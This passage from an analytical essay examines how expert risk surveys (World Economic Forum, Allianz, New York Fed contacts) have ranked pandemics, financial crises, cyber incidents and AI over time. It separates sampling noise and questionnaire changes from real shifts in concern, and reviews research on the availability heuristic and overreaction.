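The Forum's respondents ranked pandemics fourth by impact in 2007 and fifth in 2008, but left them out of the top five published in January 2009. Five months later, the World Health Organization declared swine flu a pandemic. Pandemics were still missing from the top five in the 2010 edition, perhaps because swine flu turned out to be milder than people had feared.

"Rapid and massive spread of infectious diseases" returned to the top five by impact in January 2015, in second place, after Ebola had killed thousands of people in West Africa. A year later it was gone again. It had risen at least four places, one short of the gain that would guarantee it a place in the table above, but it is the clearest example of a surge that lasted a single edition. It did not enter the likelihood list, so respondents had come to see such an outbreak as terrible but not especially likely.

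In January 2019, less than a year before the first known cases of Covid-19, neither top five included a disease. Concern had fallen although the danger was unchanged, so a forecaster who used the Forum's ranking as a guide to probability would have wrongly lowered their estimate. Concern surged again with Covid-19 and seems to have faded again. Pandemics rose sharply on Allianz's list but were outside its top ten again by the 2026 edition. The World Economic Forum says societal polarisation is the only risk that stayed in its top ten over both two and ten years in every edition from 2022 to 2026, so infectious diseases must have been missing from at least one of those lists, even in the years straight after the pandemic.

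### The financial crisis and its successors

Asset price collapse ranked first by impact in every Forum edition from 2007 to 2010, fell to fourth in 2011 and then dropped off the list. By likelihood, it rose from fifth in 2007 to first in 2008, stayed first through 2010 and was out of the top five in 2011. That four-place rise narrowly fails to meet the rule, but the case is included because the label disappeared from the rankings much sooner than the fear it described faded.

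Fiscal crises, in which governments struggle to pay their debts, ranked first by impact in 2011 and 2014, and "major systemic financial failure" ranked first in 2012 and 2013. Some kind of financial or fiscal danger led the impact list for eight editions in a row through 2014. None was in the top five by impact in 2015, and the only economic risk to reach it again before 2020 was an energy price shock in 2016.

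This surge outlasted all the others on the Forum's lists, probably because the harm went on for years. Banks failed first, and then governments that had borrowed to rescue banks and support their economies came under strain. Concern lasted about four years if measured by the label alone, but eight if measured by subject.

The next economic surge was much shorter. The cost of living was the top two-year risk in the January 2023 edition, after a sharp rise in energy and food prices. By January 2025 no economic risk was left in the two-year top ten. The related energy crisis risk on Allianz's list dropped from 22% to 12% in one edition. Its persistence was at most 55% (12 ÷ 22), because any pre-crisis share above zero would make the result smaller.

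### Why cyber incidents stayed

Cyber incidents, by contrast, have ranked first in every edition of Allianz's list since 2022, so their persistence measured by rank is 100% after one, two and three editions.

The rankings of cyber risks elsewhere were uneven at first. The Forum's respondents ranked the breakdown of critical information infrastructure first by likelihood in 2007, but lost interest in it within a year. Cyberattacks came fourth on the likelihood list in 2012, dropped out, returned in fifth place in 2014, dropped out again for three editions, and then ranked third in 2018 and fifth in 2019. The rankings later became steady, with cyber insecurity seventh on the two-year severity list in 2022 and sixth in 2026.

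Concern about cyberattacks stays high because new ones keep happening, and they hit banks, hospitals and car manufacturers alike. Allianz asks people about their own industry, so almost every respondent can think of a recent example. The survey item is also broad enough to include new threats, such as malware written with language models. Long memories of particular attacks probably don't explain the concern. Tosun, cited by Costola and colleagues, found that investors' attention after a cyberattack moves markets only briefly.

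The New York Fed's contacts have watched the same attacks but have not kept cyber risk near the top of their list. Cyberattacks came last among the 12 shocks they cited in autumn 2025 and reached the top five only a year later, though the contacts rated a successful attack among the shocks with the worst consequences throughout that time. They are asked about risks to the whole US financial system, which no cyberattack has yet brought down, whereas Allianz asks about risks to companies, which suffer attacks constantly. A risk seems to stay high on a list more because incidents that fit the survey's question keep happening than because of how dangerous it is.

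### Did the worry come before the harm?

Sometimes it did. The table compares the date of each surge with the date of the events that respondents feared.

| Risk | When respondents moved it up | When the harm came | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset price collapse | Already 1st by impact in January 2007 | Credit crisis from August 2007, bank failures in 2008 | Before |
| Infectious diseases | January 2015 | Ebola epidemic in 2014 | After |
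| Conflict between states | January 2015 | Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 | After |
| Involuntary migration | January 2016 | Refugee crisis in Europe in 2015 | After |
| Trade | August to October 2024 | Tariffs and market turmoil in April 2025 | Before |
| Long-term rates | September to October 2025 | Marked rise in yields during 2026 | Before |
| Oil shock | March to April 2026 | War from the end of February 2026 | After |

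Geopolitical risks belong in both groups. The share of the New York Fed's contacts who cited them rose from 23% in spring 2025 to nearly half that autumn, but reached 75% only after the war had begun.

The three risks that respondents saw coming had built up in public for months, in house prices, campaign promises about tariffs and US government borrowing. Epidemics and wars came with far less notice, and respondents moved them up the list after the damage had started, when a forecaster could learn little from the ranking that wasn't already in the news. Seven cases are too few to establish a rule, so this pattern still needs testing. Concern also doesn't always last after an early warning. Trade and interest rates both dropped down the list within a year of the first alarm.

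### Which of these does AI resemble?

AI's path in the New York Fed's survey looks little like oil's. Its share has climbed in steps, from 9% in spring 2025 to 87%, with no single turning point. That is closer to the path of geopolitical risks, which climbed for two rounds but then lost at least 62% of their rise within six months. A gradual climb therefore doesn't rule out a quick fall. If AI lost 62% of its rise over the same period, its share would be below 40% by spring 2027.

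The contacts' fears about AI are largely financial, so AI most resembles asset price collapse, which the Forum's respondents named before the harm occurred and which stayed at the top for years under several names. A crash in AI shares might push AI down the list, because contacts would cite falling markets, credit losses or unemployment instead. The Federal Reserve already separately counts a general fall in the price of risky assets, which 52% of contacts named in autumn 2026.

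The operational and legal problems with AI that worry Allianz's respondents resemble cyber incidents because they could affect any industry repeatedly. But few AI losses have been confirmed so far. If AI claims start to come in every year, AI could stay near the top of the rankings for as long as cyber incidents have. Otherwise, it could drop as quickly as the energy crisis did.

The Forum's experts rank AI high only on the ten-year list. Geoeconomic confrontation, the use of tariffs, sanctions and similar tools against rival countries, also started on that list, where it ranked ninth in both 2022 and 2023. After a series of trade disputes, it led the two-year list by January 2026. AI could follow the same route if its harms become frequent enough for the Forum's respondents to expect them soon. In that case, its surge on the two-year list has not yet begun.

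## How much of a swing is noise?

Some of AI's rise in the rankings is noise, but most of it is not. Measurement noise is movement caused by who answered, how few people answered or how the organisers worded the question, rather than by a change in opinion. A forecaster has to remove it before asking why AI rose or how long it will stay high.

### Twenty contacts and a large percentage

With so few contacts, each of the New York Fed's percentages has a wide margin of error.

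| Round | Contacts who named AI | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | 2 of 22 | 9% | 3% to 28% |
| Autumn 2025 | 7 of 23 | 30% | 16% to 51% |
| Spring 2026 | 10 of 20 | 50% | 30% to 70% |
| Autumn 2026 | 20 of 23 | 87% | 68% to 95% |

The intervals come from Wilson's method, which works well for small groups. Each interval is the range of shares in a large pool of similar investors that could easily have produced the count beside it.

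Fisher's exact test can compare two such rounds. Suppose each contact's answer is written on a card. Autumn 2025 and spring 2026 together give 43 cards, 17 of them marked "AI". The real split put ten AI cards in spring and seven in autumn. If the cards were shuffled and 20 were dealt into a pile for spring, a split at least as unlikely as the real one would turn up in about 22% of deals. The rise from 30% to 50% is therefore well within what chance would produce. Spring and autumn 2026 also give 43 cards, 30 of them marked "AI", but a split at least as unlikely as the real one would turn up in only 1.8% of deals.

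The rise from 9% to 30% during 2025 could also be noise, since chance alone would produce a rise that large 13% of the time. The full climb from 9% to 50% and the climb from 30% to 87% are unlikely to be noise, since chance would produce climbs that large only 0.6% and 0.02% of the time, respectively. With groups this small, comparing results a year apart is much more informative than comparing results six months apart.

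These figures are only a minimum check, because the test assumes that the contacts are a random sample, but the New York Fed's staff approach people they already deal with. Two contacts who read the same research may in effect give one opinion twice, which makes the true noise larger than the test allows for. It also matters how many contacts return from one round to the next, which the summaries in the Federal Reserve reports don't include. Only three of the 23 autumn contacts left AI out, so if all 20 spring contacts answered again in autumn 2026, at least seven of the ten who had left it out in spring must have changed their minds. If the staff called 23 new people, some of the rise could come from the choice of whom to call.

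The staff also have to sort the answers into categories. In spring 2026, several contacts who feared a fall in share prices said that worries about AI valuations could trigger it, so such an answer could reasonably go under AI, falling markets or both. *美联储重磅报告：AI推高股票估值，数据中心热潮堪比本世纪初互联网* (樊, 2026), a Chinese news article, reported that by the autumn the AI item also covered complicated financing. If the staff had filed one of the 20 autumn answers elsewhere, the 1.8% would have been 4.8%. If they had filed two elsewhere, it would have been 6.4%, above the 5% that researchers usually treat as the limit.

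Journalists also tend to report whichever risk moved most. Even if opinion on all dozen risks on the list stayed the same, there would be roughly a one-in-five chance that at least one would show a swing that has only a 1.8% chance of happening to any single risk. After allowing for this, the rise over the full year is still clearly more than noise, but the rise over the last six months may not be.

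Passing this test makes luck in who was surveyed an unlikely explanation for a swing, but it doesn't show whether the concern will last. In 2025, concern about long-term interest rates rose from two of 22 contacts to ten of 23. Chance alone would produce a swing that large about 1.7% of the time, which is about as unlikely as AI's latest rise. Six months later, two thirds of the increase had gone.

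Ranks in this survey also swing widely. Persistent inflation fell from first to fifth between two rounds in 2024, according to investingLive's *The Fed's twice yearly Financial Stability Report highlights*. Newsquawk reported that private credit rose from ninth to fourth in spring 2026. AI's move from fifth to third in the same round was not unusual by comparison.

### When the people change but their minds don't

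Most rankings are cross-sections, meaning that the organisers question a new group each time, so the results can change because different people took part. A panel questions the same people again, so any change in its results would have to come from changed answers.

Suppose an insurer questions 1,000 managers, and half the bankers but only a tenth of the builders name AI. In the first year the group has 300 bankers and 700 builders, so 220 people, or 22%, name AI. In the second year it has 500 of each, and 300 people, or 30%, name AI. The share has risen eight points although no banker or builder thinks differently. With two groups, the size of this effect is:

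change from mix = change in one group's share of the sample × gap between the two groups

Here that is 20 points × 40 points, or eight points.

Allianz publishes enough data to do this calculation for company size. Companies with less than $100 million in annual revenue supplied 1,095 of the 3,778 respondents for the 2025 edition (Allianz) and 1,051 of 3,338 for the 2026 edition, so their share of the sample grew from 29.0% to 31.5%. In the 2026 edition, 36% of these respondents named AI, which means about 30% of the others did. The larger share of small companies therefore added about 0.15 of a point (2.5% of the 6-point gap) to AI's 22-point rise.

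The same change in mix matters more for risks that moved less. Only 21% of respondents from small companies named business interruption, compared with about 33% of the rest. The larger number of small companies lowered the risk's share by roughly 0.3 points, out of a total fall of two points.

AI also rose among small companies alone, where a change in the mix of company sizes cannot have caused the increase. It was new to their top ten in 2026. The tenth-ranked risk a year earlier had 11%, so "New technologies" had at most 11%, and its share rose by at least 25 points.

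The mix of countries and industries also changed. Allianz covered 106 countries and territories and 24 industries in the 2025 edition, and 97 and 23 in the next. AI ranked much higher in some countries than in others, so its global share would rise if a larger proportion of respondents came from countries where it ranked high. If 45% of respondents named AI in the most worried countries and 15% in the least worried, moving ten percentage points of the sample from the second group to the first would raise AI's share by only three points. That would already be a big change in the sample for one year, and a 22-point gain would require moving 73 points.

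Rankings for single countries are much less reliable. Allianz gives a country or industry its own ranking once it has 15 respondents, and at that size each person accounts for nearly seven percentage points.

A change of contacts could explain more of the swing in the New York Fed's survey, though probably not all of it. If every share specialist names AI and a third of the other contacts do, a group of 20 with five share specialists would produce the 50% of spring 2026. For the figure to reach 87% in the autumn with nobody changing their mind, 18 or 19 of the 23 contacts would have had to be share specialists.

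### New names and new lists

The World Economic Forum has changed its questions more than Allianz has. For the Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024*, respondents chose up to five of 20 risks as the most likely to cause a global crisis in the coming year. For the 2026 report, they chose one of 33. A risk that every respondent ranked fifth could have scored 100% in the 2024 format but would score zero in the 2026 one. The change favours risks that a minority put first over risks that many respondents consider likely but few put first.

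AI's rank can't be compared across the change in format, because the 20 options in the 2024 report included AI-generated misinformation and the bursting of a tech bubble, but not the harms of AI in general. Respondents to the 2025 edition already chose one of 33 options, so the new format doesn't explain AI's entry into the top ten a year later.

The Forum changed the severity list in the 2024 report too, by separating AI from "frontier technologies", an item that also covered quantum computing, biotechnology and geoengineering. Someone who would have given AI a five and the other technologies a three might have given the combined item a four. After the split, this person's answers would make AI look a point more dangerous and the other technologies a point less, even though their views hadn't changed. AI has no severity score of its own from before September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT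 came out, so nobody can use the Forum's lists to measure how much ChatGPT raised concern.

In the same edition the Forum added seven risks and removed three that described failures of governance, such as "Failure to mitigate climate change". A risk whose score did not change could fall seven places if all the new risks scored higher, or rise three if all the removed ones had ranked above it. The Forum also reclassified misinformation from a societal risk to a technological one, so the number of technological risks in the top ten could rise by one without any risk changing rank.

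For the 2026 report, the World Economic Forum renamed "Cyber espionage and warfare" as "Cyber insecurity". A respondent worried about ransomware attacks on hospitals might have given the old item a low score, because the attackers are usually criminals rather than spies or soldiers. The Forum considers its concepts "broadly consistent" over time, but any movement in the cyber item between the 2025 and 2026 editions could come from the new name.

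Allianz changed its label for AI less than the two short names suggest. The item's full name in the 2025 edition was "New technologies (e.g., risk impact of artificial intelligence)", so respondents who feared AI could already see where to put it. Two other changes to the form give a rough idea of how far a label can move a share. Allianz replaced "Shortage of skilled workforce" with the broader "Talent or labor issues", and the share still slipped from 9% to 8%. It also added "Biodiversity and nature risks", which 4% chose, while "Pollution event" fell from 6% to 1%, probably because some people worried about the environment preferred the new item. These changes came with movements of one to five points. AI may be more sensitive to its label than pollution is, but to explain the whole rise, the new label would have had to more than triple AI's share.

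These breaks tend to come when a forecaster most needs a comparison with earlier years, because organisers give a subject its own item when people start talking about it. They could avoid the problem by giving half the respondents the old wording and half the new wording for one edition. The difference between the halves would measure the effect of the label.

### Why neighbours trade places

Some rankings on Allianz's 2026 list depend on only a few answers. Fire and market developments both have 13%, and fire ranks higher only because slightly more people chose it. The five risks from 14th to 18th place all have 4% or 5%, so their order means almost nothing.

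Allianz highlights the rise of political risks and violence from ninth to seventh, their highest position ever. But their share rose only from 14% to 15%, and with samples of this size, chance alone can move such a share by about 1.6 points in either direction. The ranks are accurate, but the change doesn't show whether more managers are worried.

We can roughly estimate how many places chance could move a risk on the Forum's severity list. We assume that individual ratings of a risk typically differ from its average by 1.5 points, that the 33 average scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, and that about 30% of the variation in ratings comes from some people rating everything higher than others do.

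1. With 1,105 respondents, the average score of a risk has a standard error of 1.5 ÷ √1,105, or 0.045.
2. Gloomy respondents who rate everything high don't affect the order of the risks. Without their part of the variation, the error is 0.038.
3. A comparison between two editions includes this error twice, which makes it 0.053. In 19 cases out of 20, chance will move a score by less than about 0.10.
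4. In the middle of the list, neighbouring risks are only about 0.03 apart, so 0.10 is worth three or four places.
5. The neighbours' scores also move by chance, which brings the total to about four places.

The answer depends on how tightly the scores bunch together.

| Standard deviation of the 33 average scores | Gap between neighbours in mid-list | Places that chance can account for |
|---|---|---|
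| 0.3 | 0.02 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 0.03 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 3 |

A reasonable rule is to ignore moves of four places or fewer in the middle of the Forum's list, and of two or fewer near the top or bottom, where the gaps are wider. By this rule, the eight-place rises of economic downturn and inflation in the 2026 edition were more than chance, but the five-place fall of biodiversity loss was borderline. These limits are minimums because they do not account for changes in who answered, and the Forum does not weight its averages to keep the mix of regions or professions the same from year to year.

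If a list gives shares, a reader can get a similar limit by counting the risks within the margin of error above and below a given risk. On Allianz's list, macroeconomic developments had 14%, with one risk less than 1.6 points above it and two less than 1.6 points below, so a climb of one place or a drop of two would not be meaningful.

### What is left of AI's rise

| Survey and period | Published change | What remains |
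|---|---|---|
| New York Fed, autumn 2025 to spring 2026 | 30% to 50% | Nothing certain; the true change could be anything from a 9-point fall to a 45-point rise |
| New York Fed, spring to autumn 2026 | 50% to 87% | At least 9 points, or less if staff sorted the answers differently |
| New York Fed, autumn 2025 to autumn 2026 | 30% to 87% | At least 29 points |
| Allianz, 2025 to 2026 editions | 10% to 32% | About 12 points after generous allowances |
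| Clyde & Co, 2025 to 2026 (all technological risk) | 46% to 86% | About 35 points, if both rounds had 700 respondents |
| AXA experts, 2025 to 2026 | 4th to 1st | Unknown, because AXA gives no shares |
| Forum ten-year list, 2025 to 2026 editions | 6th to 5th | Nothing |
| Forum, likeliest crisis of the coming year | Outside the top ten to 8th | Nothing certain |

The remainder for Allianz is the rise minus two points for sampling, three for a large change in the mix of countries and five for the label. The sampling figure is calculated, and the other two are guesses on the high side. The remaining rise would still have more than doubled AI's share.

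AI ranked eighth among the Forum's most likely crises, only about ten respondents ahead of the risk in tenth place. Chance could easily produce a gap that small, so AI might have stayed outside the top ten if a different 1,302 people had answered.

Noise can hide a rise as well as create one. If one in ten of the Forum's respondents had rated AI a point higher, AI's average rating would have risen by 0.1, and it would probably still have ranked within two places of 30th on the two-year list.

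## Why do vivid events move experienced people?

Chance and changes in the questionnaires cannot account for most of AI's rise in the rankings, so many respondents must have changed their answers. The usual explanation is availability, the tendency to give more weight to examples that come easily to mind. Professional experience does not seem to protect people from it. Company managers and emergency doctors have overreacted to a vivid case nearby and then returned to their old habits. But the psychology is less settled than its fame suggests, and some of the research suggests that incidents among colleagues influence people more than headlines do.

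### Letters, names and overturned cars

Psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed the idea in *Availability* and tested it in ten studies. In the best known, they asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people judged first place more likely for most of the letters, presumably because it is easier to think of words that begin with K than words with K as the third letter. Paying people for accuracy made no difference.

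In another study, 99 people heard a list of 39 names and judged whether it contained more men or more women. One sex had 19 famous names and the other had 20 less famous ones. Of the 99 people, 80 wrongly thought the sex with the famous names had more names on the list. Other listeners wrote down the names they could remember, which on average included 12.3 of the famous names and 8.4 of the rest.

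Nobody can find the probability of a recession or an AI disaster by counting past cases, as they could with the frequency of a letter. For such events, Tversky and Kahneman offered observations rather than experiments. They noted that drivers who pass an overturned car feel for a while that an accident is more likely, and that a film about an accidental nuclear war can make such a war seem more likely too. They saw no reason why stockbrokers or political analysts should be less prone to such biases. Availability can also make people too calm. Tversky and Kahneman quoted a study of flood plains in which managers seemed to treat the last flood as the largest loss worth worrying about.

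Later researchers confirmed the letter result but disagree about its cause. *Many Labs 3* (2016), which repeated ten known effects in 20 university participant pools and an online sample, included the letter test. About 2,900 participants favoured the first position by half a standard deviation on average, according to FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in a public catalogue of replications. But the five consonants in the test are unusual. Most English consonants, 12 out of 20, are more common in first place, so someone who knew only this would get all five wrong without searching their memory for words. Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998) addressed this criticism in *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased* by asking German speakers about a wider set of letters, including vowels, in first and second place. The answers generally followed the real frequencies,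 except that people overestimated low values and underestimated high ones.

Psychologists also dispute whether the feeling that examples come easily to mind itself sways people. The usual experiment asks one group to recall a few examples and another to recall many, and researchers expect those who struggle to conclude that examples are rare. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), a post on a blog about research credibility, argues that publication bias (the tendency to publish positive results and shelve the others) can fully explain 200 significant findings of this kind. The only replication that researchers had registered in advance is consistent with this. Even if the blog is right, people may still judge by how many cases they remember, regardless of how hard remembering them feels.

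### Headlines or acquaintances?

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) studied how people judge the frequency of 41 causes of death in the United States. In their first experiment, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, whom the researchers regarded as some of the best-informed citizens in town, judged which cause in each of 106 pairs killed more people, and by how many times. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents together, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose strokes. Students in a later experiment thought that floods killed more people than asthma, although asthma killed nine times as many.

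The researchers suspected that newspaper coverage contributed to the bias. In the local daily, homicides appeared 9.6 times as often as suicides, although suicides were more common. The researchers tried to correct the bias by explaining to some participants how publicity and memorable details distort such judgments, and asking them to resist these influences. The explanation did not help. When participants tried to improve on earlier answers, 54% of those who had received it got closer to the truth, compared with 52% of those who had not.

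For decades, textbooks cited this study as proof that the news distorts people's sense of risk. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalysed its data together with data from a German and a Swiss replication. In all three countries, the media covered dramatic causes of death, such as tornadoes and murders, more than their death tolls justified. But only the American respondents of the 1970s overestimated the dramatic causes. The combined data were five to seven times as likely under the hypothesis that people misjudge dramatic and undramatic deaths equally as under the hypothesis that they don't.

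The cases people could recall among their own family, friends and acquaintances predicted their estimates much better. *Judgments of Risk Frequencies* (Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser, 2005), which reported the German repetition, showed why relying on such cases is sensible. For the same 41 causes, the number of cases people remembered from their own circle had a correlation of 0.87 with the real death tolls, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.43 for mentions in the press. Press mentions match less well because journalists select rare and sensational deaths, whereas people tend to remember every death in the family.

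If managers judge business risks in the same way, that would help explain why ChatGPT's release barely changed their rankings. In 2023 a manager could read about AI every day without knowing a single company it had harmed. By late 2025, after two more years of adoption, the same manager was more likely to know someone who had dealt with a chatbot's errors or a deepfaked phone call. But a citation share is closer to a measure of concern than to an estimate of frequency, such as a number of deaths, and Pachur leaves open whether the media influence what people are concerned about.

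### How worry spreads

Coverage and concern can also drive each other. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, described a chain reaction in which someone voices a fear, others repeat it, and each repetition makes the fear easier to recall and so more believable. Some people infer from others' worry that the danger is real, while others have doubts but keep quiet so as not to look callous or ignorant. Campaigners who understand this, whom the article calls availability entrepreneurs, publicise examples that suit their cause, and journalists and politicians pass them on.

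Kuran and Sunstein's cases include Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls next to a chemical dump, and Alar, a chemical that farmers sprayed on apples. These cases show that cascades can happen, but not how often, and a cascade may start from a real danger. Kuran and Sunstein accept that some campaigns do good, and they suggest a public scientific database so that people would depend less on what others appear to believe.

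Risk rankings may create a small cascade of their own. An insurer announces that AI has jumped to second place, newspapers report it, and respondents have read the news by the time they fill in the next autumn's survey. Some respondents are brokers and risk consultants who discuss the ranking with clients. A risk manager who leaves AI off the form might feel out of touch. We can only guess how much this adds to AI's share.

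Fear can also make people ignore probability. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) describes an experiment in which people read a vivid account of the cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water and said how much they would pay to remove it. They offered about the same whether the risk was small or ten times as large. In a second experiment, people named the price at which they would accept the chance of a painful but harmless electric shock, and the price was no different for a 1% chance than for certainty. A risk's citation share could therefore jump because the danger had become more frightening, even if nobody thought it had become more likely.

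### A formula for overshooting

The economists Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer turned this kind of overreaction into mathematics in *Diagnostic Expectations and Credit Cycles*, published in 2018. They assume that people give too much weight to the outcomes that the latest news has made more likely. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, this assumption leads to a simple rule:

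estimate = rational estimate + θ × (rational estimate now − rational estimate before the news)

The part in brackets is the latest surprise, and θ (theta) measures how strongly someone overreacts to it. Someone with a θ of 0 is rational, and someone with a θ of 1 in effect counts the news twice. The economists estimated a θ of about 0.9 from analysts' forecasts of credit spreads, the extra interest that risky borrowers pay.

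Suppose managers initially estimate a 10% chance that an AI failure will cost their company more than a million dollars in the coming year. Then a competitor suffers a widely publicised failure, which would justify raising the estimate to 14%. Nothing happens in the next period.

| | Before the failure | Just after it | Next period, no news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational estimate | 10% | 14% | 14% |
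| Latest surprise | 0 | +4 points | 0 |
| Overreaction (0.9 × surprise) | 0 | +3.6 points | 0 |
| Managers' estimate | 10% | 17.6% | 14% |

The managers overshoot by 3.6 points and then come back down by the same amount without hearing any reassuring news. An outsider who knew θ could have predicted the fall. However large the surprise, a share θ ÷ (1 + θ) of the rise disappears. Here that share is 47%, and the other 53% of the rise was justified.

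The return to the rational estimate is visible only if the news stops. If a second failure had justified another four points, the managers' estimate would have risen straight from 17.6% to 21.6%, and their overreaction would have looked like steadily growing concern. AI's share in the New York Fed's survey is still rising, so any overshoot there could be hidden in the same way. People overshoot on good news too. If the rational estimate had dropped from 14% to 12% in the last period, the managers' estimate would have fallen to 10.2%.

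The formula applies to probability estimates, not to citation shares, and it doesn't specify how long a "period" is. That length has to come from observing how long people take to calm down.

### Doctors, managers and householders

A vivid case can change how emergency doctors test patients, but only briefly. Dan Ly's *The Influence of the Availability Heuristic on Physicians in the Emergency Department* (2021) covers 7,370 doctors at 104 US veterans' hospitals and about 417,000 visits by patients who were short of breath, which can be a sign of a blood clot in the lung. The doctors tested for a clot in 9% of visits. In the ten days after one of a doctor's patients turned out to have a clot, that doctor's testing rate rose by 1.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Over the following 50 days, Ly found no significant difference from normal. One patient's clot is hardly any evidence that the next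 patient has one, so the brief rise looks like an effect of the availability heuristic.

*Do Managers Overreact to Salient Risks?*, a 2017 paper by the economists Olivier Dessaint and Adrien Matray, compares firms headquartered just outside the area a hurricane had damaged with firms farther away. In the year after the hurricane, the nearby firms increased their cash holdings by about 0.8% of total assets relative to the distant ones and wrote more about hurricane risk in their financial reports, even though the danger of another hurricane had not changed. The extra cash was gone within about two years.

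Dessaint and Matray found that American firms in earthquake zones also built up cash after violent earthquakes in other countries, which could hardly have harmed business at home. They looked at earthquakes to address the possibility that the storm had hurt the neighbours' customers, which would have made holding more cash prudent.

Justin Gallagher's *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014) studies householders rather than professionals. The number of flood insurance policies in a community rose by about 9% in the year after a flood, then fell back to its old level over roughly nine years. Communities that had escaped the flood but shared a television market with flooded ones reacted a third as strongly. News coverage seems to have had some effect, but less than being flooded. Some people in the dry communities must also have known someone whose house had flooded, which may explain part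 of their reaction.

| Who reacted | To what | Size of the reaction | Back to normal after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency doctors | A clot in one of their own patients | Testing up by 15% | About 10 days |
| Company managers | A hurricane that hit neighbours | Cash up by 0.8% of assets | About 2 years |
| Householders | A flood in their community | Policies up by 9% | About 9 years |

These times come from behaviour rather than questionnaires, so they are a separate check on how quickly concern fades. They vary enormously, perhaps partly because the groups work at different paces. A doctor sees new patients every day, who soon displace the memorable one. Managers review their cash every quarter, but a household that has bought insurance may keep renewing it out of habit long after the fear has gone.

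An annual ranking would miss a ten-day reaction unless the event fell during the fieldwork or just before it. The managers' reaction would show up in one or two editions, and a reaction like the householders' would show up in nearly a decade of editions. The respondents to the main risk rankings are closest in occupation to the managers. If a single event caused AI's rise in the rankings, a reasonable first guess is that the effect would wear off in two years, although surges in the New York Fed's survey have often faded faster.

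### How to show that an event caused a shift

Dessaint and Matray could identify a reaction because they knew which firms had been near the event and when it had happened. Survey organisers can do something similar when an unexpected event happens while they are collecting responses. People who answered the day before should be much like people who answered the day after, so the difference between their answers estimates the event's effect.

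The Bank of Canada's 2026 survey could have allowed such a test, since war broke out on its sixth day, but only 54 people took part. If 15 had replied before the war and 39 after, the share naming a given risk would have had to differ by about 30 percentage points between the two groups for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

Even with thousands of respondents the comparison can go wrong. People who reply promptly may differ from those who need two reminders, and other news may break in the same week. Researchers can check whether the early and late groups have similar jobs and nationalities, and whether answers also shifted on an ordinary day when nothing happened. They can do better still if they find people whom the event did not reach:

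effect = change among people who were exposed − change among people who were not

Suppose AI's share rises by 12 points among managers who had heard about an incident and by five points among those who had not. The estimated effect of the incident is then seven points, because something else must have caused the five-point rise common to both groups. Surveying the same people twice removes the problem of early and late repliers, but the first survey may itself make them think about the subject.

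### A Harvard audience and the Swedish opinion pages

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey that attendees took before and after a book talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, put counterarguments to him, and then the audience asked questions. The event lasted about an hour. Both times, attendees gave the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies went on developing it largely unimpeded.

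About 180 people attended and 89 answered both times. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, with 29 people raising their estimate, six lowering it and 54 leaving it unchanged. The largest shift was among the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the arguments. Nine of them raised their estimate, none lowered it and their average rose by 12 points. None of the ten who called themselves experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

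There was no comparison group, the speaker helped to write up the results, and people who had just heard him may have wanted to agree with him. The results also don't show whether the shift lasted a week. Availability could explain the difference between newcomers and experts if familiarity protects people from a vivid argument, but so could rational learning, because newcomers had more to learn. Many of the executives who answer the risk surveys have long experience in business but are new to AI, so under either explanation their seniority may make little difference on this subject.

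*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examined public debate in Sweden rather than public opinion. A search of Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 found 74 opinion articles that were really about AI. Three coders judged whether each article's main argument concerned a short-term risk, such as biased police software, a long-term or existential risk, or no risk. They classed 31 articles as short-term, 11 as long-term and 32 as neither. The number of articles rose sharply from January 2023, weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Articles about short-term risks increased most, while those about long-term risks increased only modestly.

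The timing suggests that ChatGPT caused the increase, but the study had no comparison, such as articles about another technology, to show how much the debate would have grown anyway. The numbers are also small, and one mathematician wrote four of the 11 long-term articles. Still, Swedish commentators reacted within about two months, far sooner than Allianz's respondents, perhaps because opinion writers need a topic that is in the news.

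### Real information, or the board's agenda?

Respondents may be right to rank AI higher after an event. When Mythos was restricted, Gartner's respondents learned how well a model could attack software, so they had good reason to worry more. Managers learn little from a hurricane that misses them, because they can already estimate the odds from decades of weather records. There are no such records for AI, so a rational person should react more strongly to an early AI incident than to one more hurricane.

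New information and a vivid memory can cause the same jump in concern, so what happens later is better evidence of the cause than the jump itself. A rise based on information should last until the facts change, while one based on a vivid memory should fade with the memory. But justified concern can also fade because people have dealt with the danger, as would happen if software companies repaired the flaws that AI had found.

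Respondents may also name whatever their board is discussing. A risk manager who has spent October preparing a paper on AI for the directors will naturally put AI on the form in November. That answer honestly reports what the company is focused on, even if the manager doesn't think a loss has become more likely. Directors read newspapers, and Bruinsma and colleagues cite research showing that in Sweden, issues that received more news coverage tended to become more important to the public. Headlines could therefore push AI up a ranking through the board's agenda even if they didn't change anyone's risk estimates, just as they seem not to have changed estimates for causes of death.

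Survey organisers could separate these explanations by also asking respondents how likely a defined AI loss is in the coming year and whether their board has discussed AI in the past three months. If AI's citation share rose only at companies whose boards had discussed it, while the probability estimates stayed the same, board agendas would best explain the rise. If the estimates rose as well, even where boards had not discussed AI, respondents would be reacting to the event itself, and the next few editions of the survey would show whether they had overreacted.

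## Are the swings overreactions or late corrections?

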